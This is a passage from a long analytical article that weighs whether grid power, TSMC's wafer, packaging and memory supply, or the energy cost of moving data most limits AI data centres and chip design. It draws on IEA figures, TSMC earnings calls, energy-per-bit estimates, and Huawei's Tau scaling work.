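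Existing connections are not all full, either. The same article puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts. If they ran at that level all year, they would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours, more than twice what data centres used in 2025. Some of the capacity has been added since then, and some is kept spare in case of a breakdown. Owners also tend to ask for a bigger connection than they need at first and then fill the building with servers over time. The figure includes ordinary data centres too, which run their equipment less hard than AI sites do. So the argument from a fixed power supply applies much better to a full AI site in a crowded region than to the average data centre.

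In a passage quoted by Asianet Newsable, the IEA lists advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment together as being in short supply. Its forecast also starts from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, so a shortage of chips would lower the forecast just as a shortage of power would. Tom's Hardware was less even-handed when it summed up the agency's findings by saying that power grids, rather than AI chips, are the real bottleneck.

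### Why the grid responds slowly

A factory owner can order a rack of processors and have it running within months. A large electricity supply takes longer because it requires several slow jobs, many of which cannot start until an earlier one is finished.

A data centre developer first applies to the local grid operator, whose engineers work out whether nearby lines and substations can carry the load and which of them would need reinforcing. The result depends on who else gets connected. Developers often apply in several places for a single project, so engineers spend time assessing data centres that nobody will build. The IEA counted more than 2,500 gigawatts in connection queues, according to Data Centre Magazine's *IEA Warns Grids Must Scale for Data Centre Surge*, but that total includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres.

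If the lines are too small, new ones are needed, and these usually require permission from every district they cross. Tom's Hardware reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete and that transmission works can take three to five times longer. The developer Crusoe is building data centres for OpenAI at Abilene in Texas, and Oracle's Larry Ellison spoke in January 2025 of as many as 20 buildings there. People involved in the project told Vaughan that the Texas grid could supply only eight until new lines were ready several years later.

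Manufacturers also need two to three years to deliver large transformers, which lower the high voltage of transmission lines to a level buildings can use. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) put transformers, gas turbines, grid connections, new lines, memory chips and advanced packaging on a single timeline of bottlenecks that runs from about two years to six.

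Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity on site, usually from gas. Spending on generators can shorten the wait for power, but it provides less certainty than a grid connection. Developers also have to wait for turbines. Orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA, and Vaughan reported waits of five to seven years for large turbines, while makers of small ones had sold nearly everything they could build until 2028. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden jumps in load. The IEA calculates that the owner has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs, or 130 to 170 megawatts for a 100-megawatt site.

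Local opposition now causes further delays. Residents worry about their electricity bills, and they have some reason to when a utility must expand quickly. Vaughan describes a Wisconsin utility that could have to double its capacity to about 11 gigawatts by 2030 to supply two projects, from Microsoft and OpenAI. Tom's Hardware notes that the IEA has not yet found a clear link between new data centres and higher prices. Other customers' bills can even fall if a data centre uses spare capacity and pays its share of the fixed costs, but they rise if the utility has to build new lines and spreads the cost over everyone. A planning committee has to decide on a project before anyone knows whether bills will rise or fall.

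These delays are temporary. Manufacturers are adding factories for turbines and transformers, and regulators are reforming the queues. So the deployment claim is strongest for the next few years, when TSMC's customers will be using the chips they are designing now.

### Cost and availability

A Reuters report carried by CNA linked the demand for efficiency to "the cost and availability of electricity". The phrase is the reporter's summary of Zhang and does not appear in any published quotation. Cost and availability are separate problems, and for AI data centres one is much larger than the other.

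Drawing one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs about $610 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. For the equipment, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts on the *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that customers put the investment needed for one gigawatt at about $50 billion. Estimates from 2026 range from $40 billion to $50 billion, including buildings.

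If the owner writes off $50 billion over five years, the investment costs $10 billion a year before interest, and electricity is about 6 per cent of the total. If the investment is $40 billion, electricity's share is 7 per cent. Five years is probably too short for the buildings, which will outlast several generations of chips, but even if everything lasted ten years, electricity would be only 11 per cent of the total.

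Chips with 1.4 times the performance per watt would cut the electricity bill by 29 per cent for the same output. That would save the gigawatt site about $175 million a year, less than 2 per cent of its yearly costs. An owner would value the saving but would not rank it above every other improvement, since a 5 per cent cut in chip prices could easily save more.

Having no electricity costs far more than buying it. An owner who has bought the equipment but cannot switch it on loses $10 billion a year in write-offs alone. That is roughly $1,140 per undelivered megawatt-hour, sixteen times the assumed price of electricity. A month's delay costs about $830 million, more than a year's electricity bill. This explains why companies pay for gas turbines and batteries that make each megawatt-hour more expensive than it would be from the grid.

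If Zhang did mention both the cost and the availability of electricity, availability is by far the better reason for AI data centres to want efficient chips. The earlier calculation for a single processor supports this, and the figures for a whole site leave little doubt. Cost is a stronger reason if it includes what an owner pays to get power early, such as for generators, batteries and new substations, but those expenses arise because power is scarce. The cost of electricity also matters more to owners of ordinary servers, which cost much less per watt than AI processors, so electricity makes up a larger share of their expenses.

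Neither the supply nor the cost of electricity explains much about why phone chips need to be efficient. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, and charging it every night for a year costs about a dollar.

### Whether efficient chips would reduce electricity use

A common objection is that efficient chips will not lower AI's use of electricity, because people will use more AI. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same point about coal in 1865, after better steam engines had made coal power cheaper and Britain had burned more of it. Economists call the extra use a rebound, and they call it the Jevons paradox when it exceeds the original saving.

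The objection that more efficient chips won't reduce electricity use is probably right, but it doesn't undermine the deployment claim. A data center owner who is turning customers away for lack of power will use all the available power both before and after installing better chips. The better chips produce more tokens from the same electricity, as Nvidia promises. The objection does weaken the argument that efficient chips will relieve strained grids.

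Where power is not the limit, the effect of an efficiency gain on electricity use depends on demand. Electricity use equals the number of tokens divided by the tokens per joule, so after a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, it rises only if people want more than 1.4 times as many tokens. That depends largely on the price of tokens, and how the gain affects the price depends on the form it takes.

If a new chip costs the same as the old one and does the same work on 29 per cent less power, the cost of a token falls by less than 2 per cent, because electricity is about 6 per cent of that cost. Token use would have to grow by 40 per cent to cancel the power saving, which is implausible after so small a fall in cost, so total electricity use falls. If the new chip instead costs the same, uses the same power and does 1.4 times the work, the hardware cost per token also falls, and the total cost per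 token drops by 29 per cent. Electricity use then rises if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning roughly that a 1 per cent fall in price brings more than a 1 per cent rise in use. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand would grow by 66 per cent and electricity use by 18 per cent.

Nvidia's chips have mostly followed the second pattern, doing more work per chip and drawing more power, although their prices have also risen. This pattern makes a large rebound more likely than one would expect from comparing electricity bills.

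The best evidence for AI comes from the IEA, which found that the energy needed for a given AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, largely because of better software. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. These two figures don't describe quite the same work, because some of the electricity goes into training models and the mix of tasks has changed. If they did, the amount of work would have grown at least fifteenfold. The large AI companies reported that their active users tripled over the past year, and many of those users started using reasoning models, video and agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

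Short AI answers add little to data centres' electricity use. The IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. Kauf concludes that the planned investment makes sense only if energy-hungry uses such as agents keep growing fast.

TSMC's business shows the same pattern. On the October 2025 call, an analyst pointed out that the number of tokens was growing much faster than the roughly 45 per cent a year the company forecast for its AI chip revenue. Wei agreed, and explained that customers moving to newer processes could handle far more tokens with each chip. Customers had used the efficiency gains to process more tokens, and they were still asking for more chips.

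This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more useful over the same period, and the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on data centres and other investments in 2025. Some of the increase would have happened with less efficient chips, but it would have used more electricity. Agents are the most likely case of a true rebound, because few people would have a program generate tokens for hours at the prices of a few years ago.

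## The case that chip supply is the tighter limit

Through 2026, TSMC's chief executive repeatedly told customers that the company could not make enough chips. If he is right, much of the industry is in the position of the owner who has power for 1,000 processors but whose supplier can deliver only 800. The deployment claim would then be false for as long as the shortage lasted.

### What Wei said during 2026

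On 15 January 2026, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen asked C.C. Wei how TSMC allowed for the electricity that data centres would need. According to the transcript, TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei had asked the same question of a cloud provider, one of his customers' customers. The provider told him that it had begun work on its power supply five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should deal with that before anything else. Later in the call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how many gigawatts of chips TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number but said "still the bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption. Not yet." A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once.

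The cloud provider had a motive for its answer, because TSMC decides who gets scarce wafers, and a company that admitted it had nowhere to plug in its chips might lose its place to a rival. Amazon and Microsoft had both complained publicly about power only months before. Wei knows that customers oversell themselves. In July he said he believed each of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), so TSMC also checks the building sites itself.

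Wei had mixed incentives. Investors were worried about an AI bubble, and he was about to spend more than $50 billion on new capacity, so he had reason to describe demand as overwhelming. But calling TSMC the bottleneck also gives its customers a reason to try Samsung or Intel.

Wei was less clear-cut after TSMC's shareholder meeting on 4 June, a week after Zhang spoke in Amsterdam. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he said, as Wang reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026), and he described restrictions everywhere in the supply chain. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that he named power, chip capacity, manufacturing equipment and the equipment makers' own suppliers as bottlenecks. In *魏哲家哀怨「AI會爆不早講」 曝黃仁勳答案笑翻全場*, 高 reports that Wei cited Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that electricity comes first and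 enough chips second. That is hard to reconcile with what Wei said in January, but he may have been listing what AI needs without ranking the shortages, and the order was Huang's.

For the rest of the year he talked mostly about chips. In July he said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". On 15 October he said demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", according to KSAT's *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). In early December, at the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona, he told customers that he had no more wafers to share. A few minutes later, Lisa Su of AMD came on stage and asked for more, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*.

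### Why TSMC cannot quickly make more

Wei said in January that a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and he hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. TSMC has since raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, which doesn't change those dates much. The money also buys less capacity than it used to, because the equipment to make a given number of wafers costs substantially more for N2 than for N3.

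A new factory adds to chip supply slowly, even after its building is finished. TSMC had completed the shell of its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and is now installing machines. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that high-volume production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half after the shell was completed. Output then rises gradually. N2 entered volume production at the end of 2025 but brought in only 3 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third.

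TSMC can sometimes add capacity faster. In October it announced an additional N3 factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Production is due to start in the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). That is less than two years after the announcement, probably because TSMC already has a large site and a trained workforce there. The company is also converting older N5 equipment to make N3 chips, and it expects to more than double its capacity for N2 and related processes in 2027.

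Customers can't easily go elsewhere in the meantime, because TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Wei estimates that a designer needs two to three years to make full use of a new process, then another one to two years to bring the approved product to volume production.

TSMC has historically added capacity at a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). In January the company forecast that revenue from AI processors would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly ninefold overall. Higher prices and newer processes will supply some of that growth, and most new capacity will be for advanced chips, but single-digit expansion would not have been enough to meet that forecast.

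It is unclear whether the shortage will get worse before it gets better. The Korean report says TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, a Russian summary of the same October call, says the company avoided a direct answer.

#### Machines

In Arizona, Wei blamed the equipment makers. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, he pointed out executives of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told his customers to remember their faces. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. It sold a total of 44 of them in 2024.

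The newspaper adds that the equipment makers are short of memory and power-management chips, partly because AI companies have reserved the supply. This shortage is delaying production of new chipmaking machines.

Wei was joking, but he had made the same complaint in June. His finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors in July that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, though in October he acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, according to a Chinese transcript published by Wallstreetcn. The two men may not disagree by much, since TSMC can have enough machines on order to meet its plans and still want more.

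#### Packaging

An AI processor's compute dies must be packaged with memory after they are made. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base layer full of fine wiring, then attaches the assembly to a larger board. A shortage of equipment for this step delays finished processors even when good dies are available.

AI packages are also getting larger, so each one uses more of the available capacity. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 8.6 square centimetres. TSMC now produces five-reticle packages and is developing nine- and fourteen-reticle versions. A wafer of about 707 square centimetres has room for at most 16 five-reticle base layers or 5 fourteen-reticle ones, and fewer in practice because rectangles waste space at the wafer's round edge. Larger packages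 hold more silicon, so computing power per wafer need not fall, but a packaging line that processes wafers at the same rate produces far fewer packages.

Advanced packaging rose from about 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 to slightly over 10 per cent in 2025, and TSMC expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, while total revenue grew quickly. Wei said in July that he welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T. A supplier rarely welcomes a competitor unless it has more orders than it can fill, although EMIB-T's success would also let TSMC sell more wafers.

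#### Memory

The stacks beside the compute dies are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, and TSMC cannot relieve a shortage by building its own factories. HBM also takes silicon from other products, since Micron has estimated that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same number of bits.

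Prices show how scarce memory has become. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, which means production costs took only 14 per cent of its revenue. TSMC's margin was 67.7 per cent. According to United Daily News, Su said in November that AMD was planning for worldwide PC shipments to fall by more than 10 per cent in 2027 as component prices rose.

Su also warned that enlarging one stage of production would not be enough. If the industry has wafers for 100 processors, packaging for 90 and memory for 80, it can ship only 80, and a new wafer factory would not raise that number. Wei's remarks about wafers in January, packaging in July and machines in December may describe a single shortage that moved from one stage to another. Each stage has its own waiting time, so total output grows slowly even when every supplier is investing.

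### Whether money can buy power

The case that chip supply is the tighter limit is strongest if a rich company can buy its way out of a power shortage but not a chip shortage. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued along these lines in December 2025. It estimated that power makes up about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so AI companies could afford to pay far more for it than other users. It said gas, solar power and flexible demand could meet the need. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, made a similar case for on-site gas generators, estimating that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10–12 billion a year.

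A one-gigawatt site that brings in $11 billion a year would earn an extra $5.5 billion by opening six months sooner. If power from on-site gas generators costs twice the $70 per megawatt-hour assumed for grid power, the site would spend about $610 million more a year on power, and the extra revenue would cover that for nine years.

The generators are affordable too. An owner might build 1.5 gigawatts of generation for one gigawatt of demand, which is the middle of the IEA's range for a site without a grid connection. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, that costs $3.75 billion, compared with $40–50 billion for the data centre.

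These calculations make the case look stronger than it is, because they count all the revenue as a gain. An owner who expects the delay can order the chips later or install them at another site, and then loses only the profit. The owner could lose the full $5.5 billion only if the chips would otherwise sit unused.

Having data centres draw less grid power when demand peaks is cheaper still. Grid companies build for those few hours a year, and much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent at peak times, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours. An AI site earning $11 billion a year would lose about $28 million by doing so, or it could keep running on batteries. A battery that could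 power a 100-megawatt site for four hours would cost $100 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, about 2 per cent of the cost of building the site.

The Duke calculation compared total generation with total demand and left out the limits of local power lines, which developers are often waiting for. Batteries also can't help a site that has no grid connection.

#### When everybody bids at once

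A more serious objection is that paying more moves a buyer up the queue without shortening it. If Microsoft pays a gas turbine maker extra for an earlier slot, a power company gets its turbine later, and the number of turbines stays the same. Higher prices do persuade turbine makers to expand, but they do the same for chipmakers.

The better argument is that power has more substitutes than TSMC's wafers do. A data centre owner who can't get a large turbine can use small ones, piston engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries, all sold by dozens of companies. Each is more expensive or less convenient, but none requires redesigning the data centre's processors. A chip designer who can't get enough wafers from TSMC has two serious alternatives, Samsung and Intel, and faces years of work before either can deliver the same product.

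AI companies can also take chip capacity from other buyers. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, smartphones fell from 32 to 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue, while high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose from 55 to 68 per cent. Much of this shift came from growth in computing, since phone revenue fell far less than its share did. If TSMC moved all its remaining smartphone capacity to high-performance computing, it could supply roughly 30 per cent more chips for that category. This would be a large one-off gain, but AI demand could absorb it within a year, and it would leave Apple without processors for new iPhones.

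TSMC also doesn't sell its wafers to the highest bidder. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase in wafer prices, and that he wanted them to trust him. TSMC therefore negotiates allocations at prices below what the most desperate buyer would pay. Some of the unmet demand would disappear at a higher price, so the size of the shortage Wei describes depends partly on TSMC's own pricing. Grid operators also ration connections by queue rather than by price, so comparing the price of a wafer with the price of a megawatt-hour doesn't show which is scarcer.

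On balance, the argument that money can buy power is strong for one company with several years to plan, such as the cloud provider Wei quoted, but much weaker for an entire industry trying to open sites in 2026 and 2027.

### The electricity that TSMC itself needs

When Chen asked about power for data centres, Wei replied, "I worry about the electricity in Taiwan first," and said he needed enough of it to expand without limits. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023, around 9 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, and it has opened more factories since. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025.

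A unit of electricity supports far more AI computing in a chip factory than in a data centre. AI processors brought in a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025. If they used a similar share of its electricity, making them took about 5 terawatt-hours. The large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew by some 7 gigawatts a year, which would use about 61 terawatt-hours a year if run continuously. TSMC does not make all the parts, and revenue is a crude guide to energy use, but a shortage of one terawatt-hour at chip factories in Taiwan could still hold back far more AI computing than the same shortage at data centres in Texas.

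Customers would experience a power shortage in Taiwan as a shortage of chips. The power shortage would not directly support the deployment claim, because a processor that does more work per joule does not necessarily take less energy to make. Newer processes generally need more energy to make chips because they add steps and use extreme-ultraviolet machines more heavily.

### Whether Wei and Zhang contradict each other

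Zhang's published quotation is compatible with everything Wei said, because Zhang spoke about what customers want improved and Wei about how many chips he can deliver. On TSMC's January call, where Wei said wafers were the bottleneck, UBS analyst Sunny Lin asked why customers were moving to N2 although the cost of each transistor was rising. Wei replied that products now need low power consumption and high speed, which agrees with Zhang's statement.

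The two executives are also talking about different years. TSMC's customers now start working with it at least two to three years ahead, so a designer who told Zhang in spring 2026 what to improve was probably thinking of a chip for 2028 or 2029. Wei hopes the new factories will have narrowed the gap by then. A company that is short of wafers today can reasonably expect to be short of electricity when its next chip arrives.

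But timing reconciles them only if the chip shortage eases. On TSMC's July call, Wei said he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. Customers who believed wafers would still be scarce would have most reason to ask for more work from each wafer, which energy efficiency does not automatically provide.

Better energy efficiency can get more computing out of each wafer when heat limits the chip. TSMC says its A14 process will fit close to 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area than N2, and run 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power. If work rises in proportion to both, each square centimetre of silicon does 32 to 38 per cent more, but the extra circuits also draw about 20 per cent more power. A designer whose package is already as hot as its cooling allows cannot use the whole gain without reducing the energy of each operation. It makes sense for that designer to rank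 efficiency first even during a chip shortage, though a designer with cooling to spare would benefit more from greater density.

Sterling's paraphrase about the "main constraint" is harder to reconcile with what Wei said. If it refers to the design of future chips, Wei did not contradict it. But many readers will have taken it to mean that electricity was holding AI back more than chip supply was, and Wei had told investors the opposite four months earlier.

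## The case that moving data costs more than computing

Before a chip can multiply two numbers it has to fetch them, and fetching them from memory takes far more energy than multiplying them. Some chip designers therefore think that moving data between memory, chips and racks is what limits AI computing, and that shorter connections would help more than better transistors.

### Energy per operation and per bit

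Engineers measure these energies in picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published a table of these energies that designers still quote. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the table's best-known comparison. Reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or 20 to 41 per bit, while an arithmetic operation took only a few. The survey attributes the figures to a modern process, but they are for 45-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2007.

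The energy needed to move data and to compute has fallen since. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026), a Harvard proposal for a new AI processor, gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the high-bandwidth memory on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11.68 picojoules per bit for the memory of Nvidia's older H100 and 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation. It bases both figures on another team's measurements.

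The two memory figures differ mainly because the lower one covers only the memory stack, while the higher one also includes moving the bit into the processor. Wires inside the processor probably account for much of the difference. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that moving a bit one millimetre inside a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules. An H100 is about 28 millimetres across, so if its wires are similar, moving a bit across it takes 5.7 picojoules, more than the memory itself uses.

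| Step | Picojoules | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 0.5 to 1.0 | measurements |
| One bit along 1 mm of wire in a memory chip | 0.2 | Harvard model |
| One bit through one layer of a memory stack | 0.15 | Harvard model |
| One bit from HBM3e, memory alone | 3.4 | reported value |
| One bit from HBM into an H100 | 11.7 | measurements |
| One bit over about a metre of copper | about 5 | rule of thumb |
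| One bit through a plug-in optical module | about 19 | Nvidia's power figure |
| One bit through optics in the chip package | about 9 | TSMC's claimed halving |

The last three rows are the least certain. The copper figure is a round number for current links. The first optical figure comes from Jensen Huang's 2025 statement that a module carrying 1.6 terabits per second draws 30 watts. Copper uses less energy than optics over short distances, which is one reason Nvidia uses it to connect processors within a rack. But fast electrical signals fade within a metre or two, so longer links need optics.

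### Reading a 70-billion-parameter model

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. To produce a token, the chip normally multiplies and adds with every weight, so it has to read them all from memory. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces both the reading and the arithmetic.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes. Reading them all once would take 2.2 joules at 4 picojoules per bit, a common round figure. It would take 1.9 joules at the HBM3e figure, which covers the memory alone, and 6.5 joules at the H100 figure, which includes delivery to the processor. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic comes to 140 billion operations, or 0.07 joules at the 16-bit rate. At the H100 figure, reading takes about 90 times as much energy as calculating. Vartziotis and colleagues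 count six operations per weight, the usual number for training, but even then reading takes about 30 times as much energy.

Reading data also takes longer than computing with it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 70 gigabytes takes 21 milliseconds. At full speed, the H100 could do the arithmetic in about 0.14 milliseconds, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The gap is widening because memory bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the price of HBM bandwidth rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

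#### Sharing the read

Companies that run language models avoid most of this energy use by serving many requests together, which engineers call batching. With 64 requests in a batch, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for 64 tokens. The energy for reading weights falls to about 0.1 joules per token, while the arithmetic per token stays the same.

But each request also has its own data, the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. The chip reads the whole cache again for each new token. A model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token. At 16 bits per number, the cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes up 2.6 gigabytes. No other request can use that cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chip reads per request.

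| Millijoules per token | One short request | 64 short requests | 64 requests of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 6,541 | 102 | 102 |
| Reading the request's own cache | very little | very little | 245 |
| Arithmetic with the weights | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Total | 6,614 | 175 | 420 |

Batching thus cuts the energy per token almost 38-fold for short requests. For long requests, memory reads still use 83 per cent of the energy. With conversations of 32,000 tokens, reading the cache alone would use about a joule per token.

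The caches also limit how many requests fit in a batch. Sixty-four caches of 8,000 tokens each take up 168 gigabytes, or 238 with the weights, which would nearly fill three 80-gigabyte H100s. Adiletta and colleagues argue that services also have to keep batches small to give users quick answers from reasoning models, which may produce thousands of tokens before the answer itself.

#### What an H100 does in practice

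The example leaves out leakage and the other energy a chip uses while waiting. Adiletta and colleagues measured a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8-bit weights on four H100s, serving 32 requests at once with prompts of 16,000 tokens. The processors drew 90 per cent of their rated power while reading the prompts, but only 34 per cent while producing tokens, when they also used only 32 per cent of their memory bandwidth. Part of the reason is that each processor works on small pieces of the model, and starting each piece and exchanging results takes about as long as the work itself.

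The limit in this test was mostly delay, which is a problem for the design claim. A chip that draws a third of its rated power has cooling to spare, so better transistors would lower its electricity use but hardly make it produce tokens faster. More memory bandwidth is not the whole answer either, since two-thirds of the existing bandwidth went unused.

### Where arithmetic takes most of the energy

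Training a model and reading a long prompt are different, because the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, each with 8,192 rows. This takes 550 billion individual multiplications but only 134 million input numbers, so the chip uses each input 8,192 times.

They ran it on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell processor, with its power capped at 1,000 watts. In the standard version of the program, moving data took 17.9 per cent of the energy, and reads from HBM took 3.8 per cent. These shares come from a model that Liu and colleagues fitted to measurements. The model predicted the energy of other programs to within 0.7 per cent on average. It counts the wires inside the arithmetic units as part of the arithmetic, so a broader definition of data movement would give a larger share.

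Even so, Liu and colleagues made the chip faster by rearranging the calculation so that the chip fetched less data. Compared with the best version in Nvidia's software library, their version needed 0.6 per cent more clock cycles but used 5.6 per cent less energy, and it finished 5.2 per cent sooner. The chip was already at its power cap, so it could use the energy it saved to run at a higher clock speed. Across 60 calculations of the kind found in language models, the average gain was 4.9 per cent.

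This is some of the most direct evidence for the design claim, at least for training and for reading prompts. It also limits how much shorter connections can help with those tasks. Eliminating the 17.9 per cent would make the chip at most 22 per cent faster, and in practice less, because a higher clock needs a higher voltage.

### Huawei's Tau Scaling Law

Huawei calls its plan for faster data movement the Tau Scaling Law. He Tingbo, who runs the company's semiconductor business, presented it at a conference in Shanghai on 25 May 2026. The accompanying paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), proposes that engineers measure progress by time instead of transistor size. Tau is the time one step takes, which ranges from picoseconds for a transistor switching to seconds for a data centre job. Huawei (2026) wants to shorten it in devices, circuits, chips and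 whole systems.

The paper's formula divides tau by a factor each generation, but the factor varies by use, from about 1.3 a year for phones to as much as 10 for AI. Calling the formula a "law" overstates it, because with such a flexible factor it sets a target but predicts very little.

#### Resistance, capacitance and wire length

For a wire, the idea has a firm physical basis. To send a 1, a circuit has to fill the wire with charge, and the wire's own resistance slows the filling. The time it takes is proportional to

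τ = RC

where R is the wire's resistance and C its capacitance. Both grow with length, so doubling the length of a wire quadruples the delay unless designers add amplifiers along the way, which use power themselves. Suppose a wire one millimetre long has a resistance of 1,000 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. Then RC is 200 picoseconds, more than half a clock cycle at 3.1 gigahertz. Shortening the wire by 30 per cent brings it down to 98.

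The energy falls by less, because switching energy depends on capacitance and voltage, not resistance, so the shorter wire saves only 30 per cent. In a second paper, which TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) summarises, He Tingbo acknowledges that tau scaling is not an energy law, and that power may rise if designers use all the time saved to raise the clock speed.

#### What Huawei folds

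Huawei shortens the wires with a method it calls LogicFolding. Engineers divide a circuit between two layers of silicon and bond them with copper contacts 1.5 micrometres apart. A signal can then cross to the other layer instead of travelling sideways across the chip. According to the first paper, this shortened the wires on one processor core by about 30 per cent and removed more than half of the amplifiers that distribute the clock signal.

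The first chip of this kind is a phone processor that Huawei called Kirin 2026 during development, now sold as the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei says it has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the old chip, and that the clock speed of its main core rose by 13 per cent. The density figure presumably counts both layers, so each layer would average 119 million, fewer than the old chip. Folding therefore saves area in the phone but does not make the transistors smaller or necessarily cheaper.

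The first paper says that the power efficiency of Huawei's main core improved by 41 per cent, which would mean 29 per cent less power for the same work. TrendForce's summary of the second paper says that power fell by 41 per cent at equal performance, which would be a 69 per cent gain in efficiency. Huawei may have measured two different things, or someone may have confused the efficiency gain with the reduction in power.

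The largest saving was in the NPU, the part of the chip that runs neural networks. It did the same amount of work on 66 per cent less power, with its clock 63 per cent slower and its voltage down from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. At that clock speed it has to do about 2.7 times as much work per cycle, presumably by using more circuits in parallel. The lower voltage alone would cut switching power by 58 per cent, which leaves only a small part of the saving for shorter wires and everything else. Power per unit of area fell by 73 per cent, so the NPU must take up about a quarter more area. Folding made room for the extra circuits, but most of the saving came from running more circuits at a lower speed and voltage, which designers can also do on an ordinary chip if it has enough area.

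#### What outsiders have found

The chip does contain two working layers. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the reviewer Geekerwan had a laboratory slice one open. In the main core, most of the calculating circuits are in the upper layer, with their fast local memory directly below. Other large parts of the chip also span both layers. Geekerwan believes the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made the two layers using different manufacturing processes, but neither SMIC nor Huawei has confirmed this.

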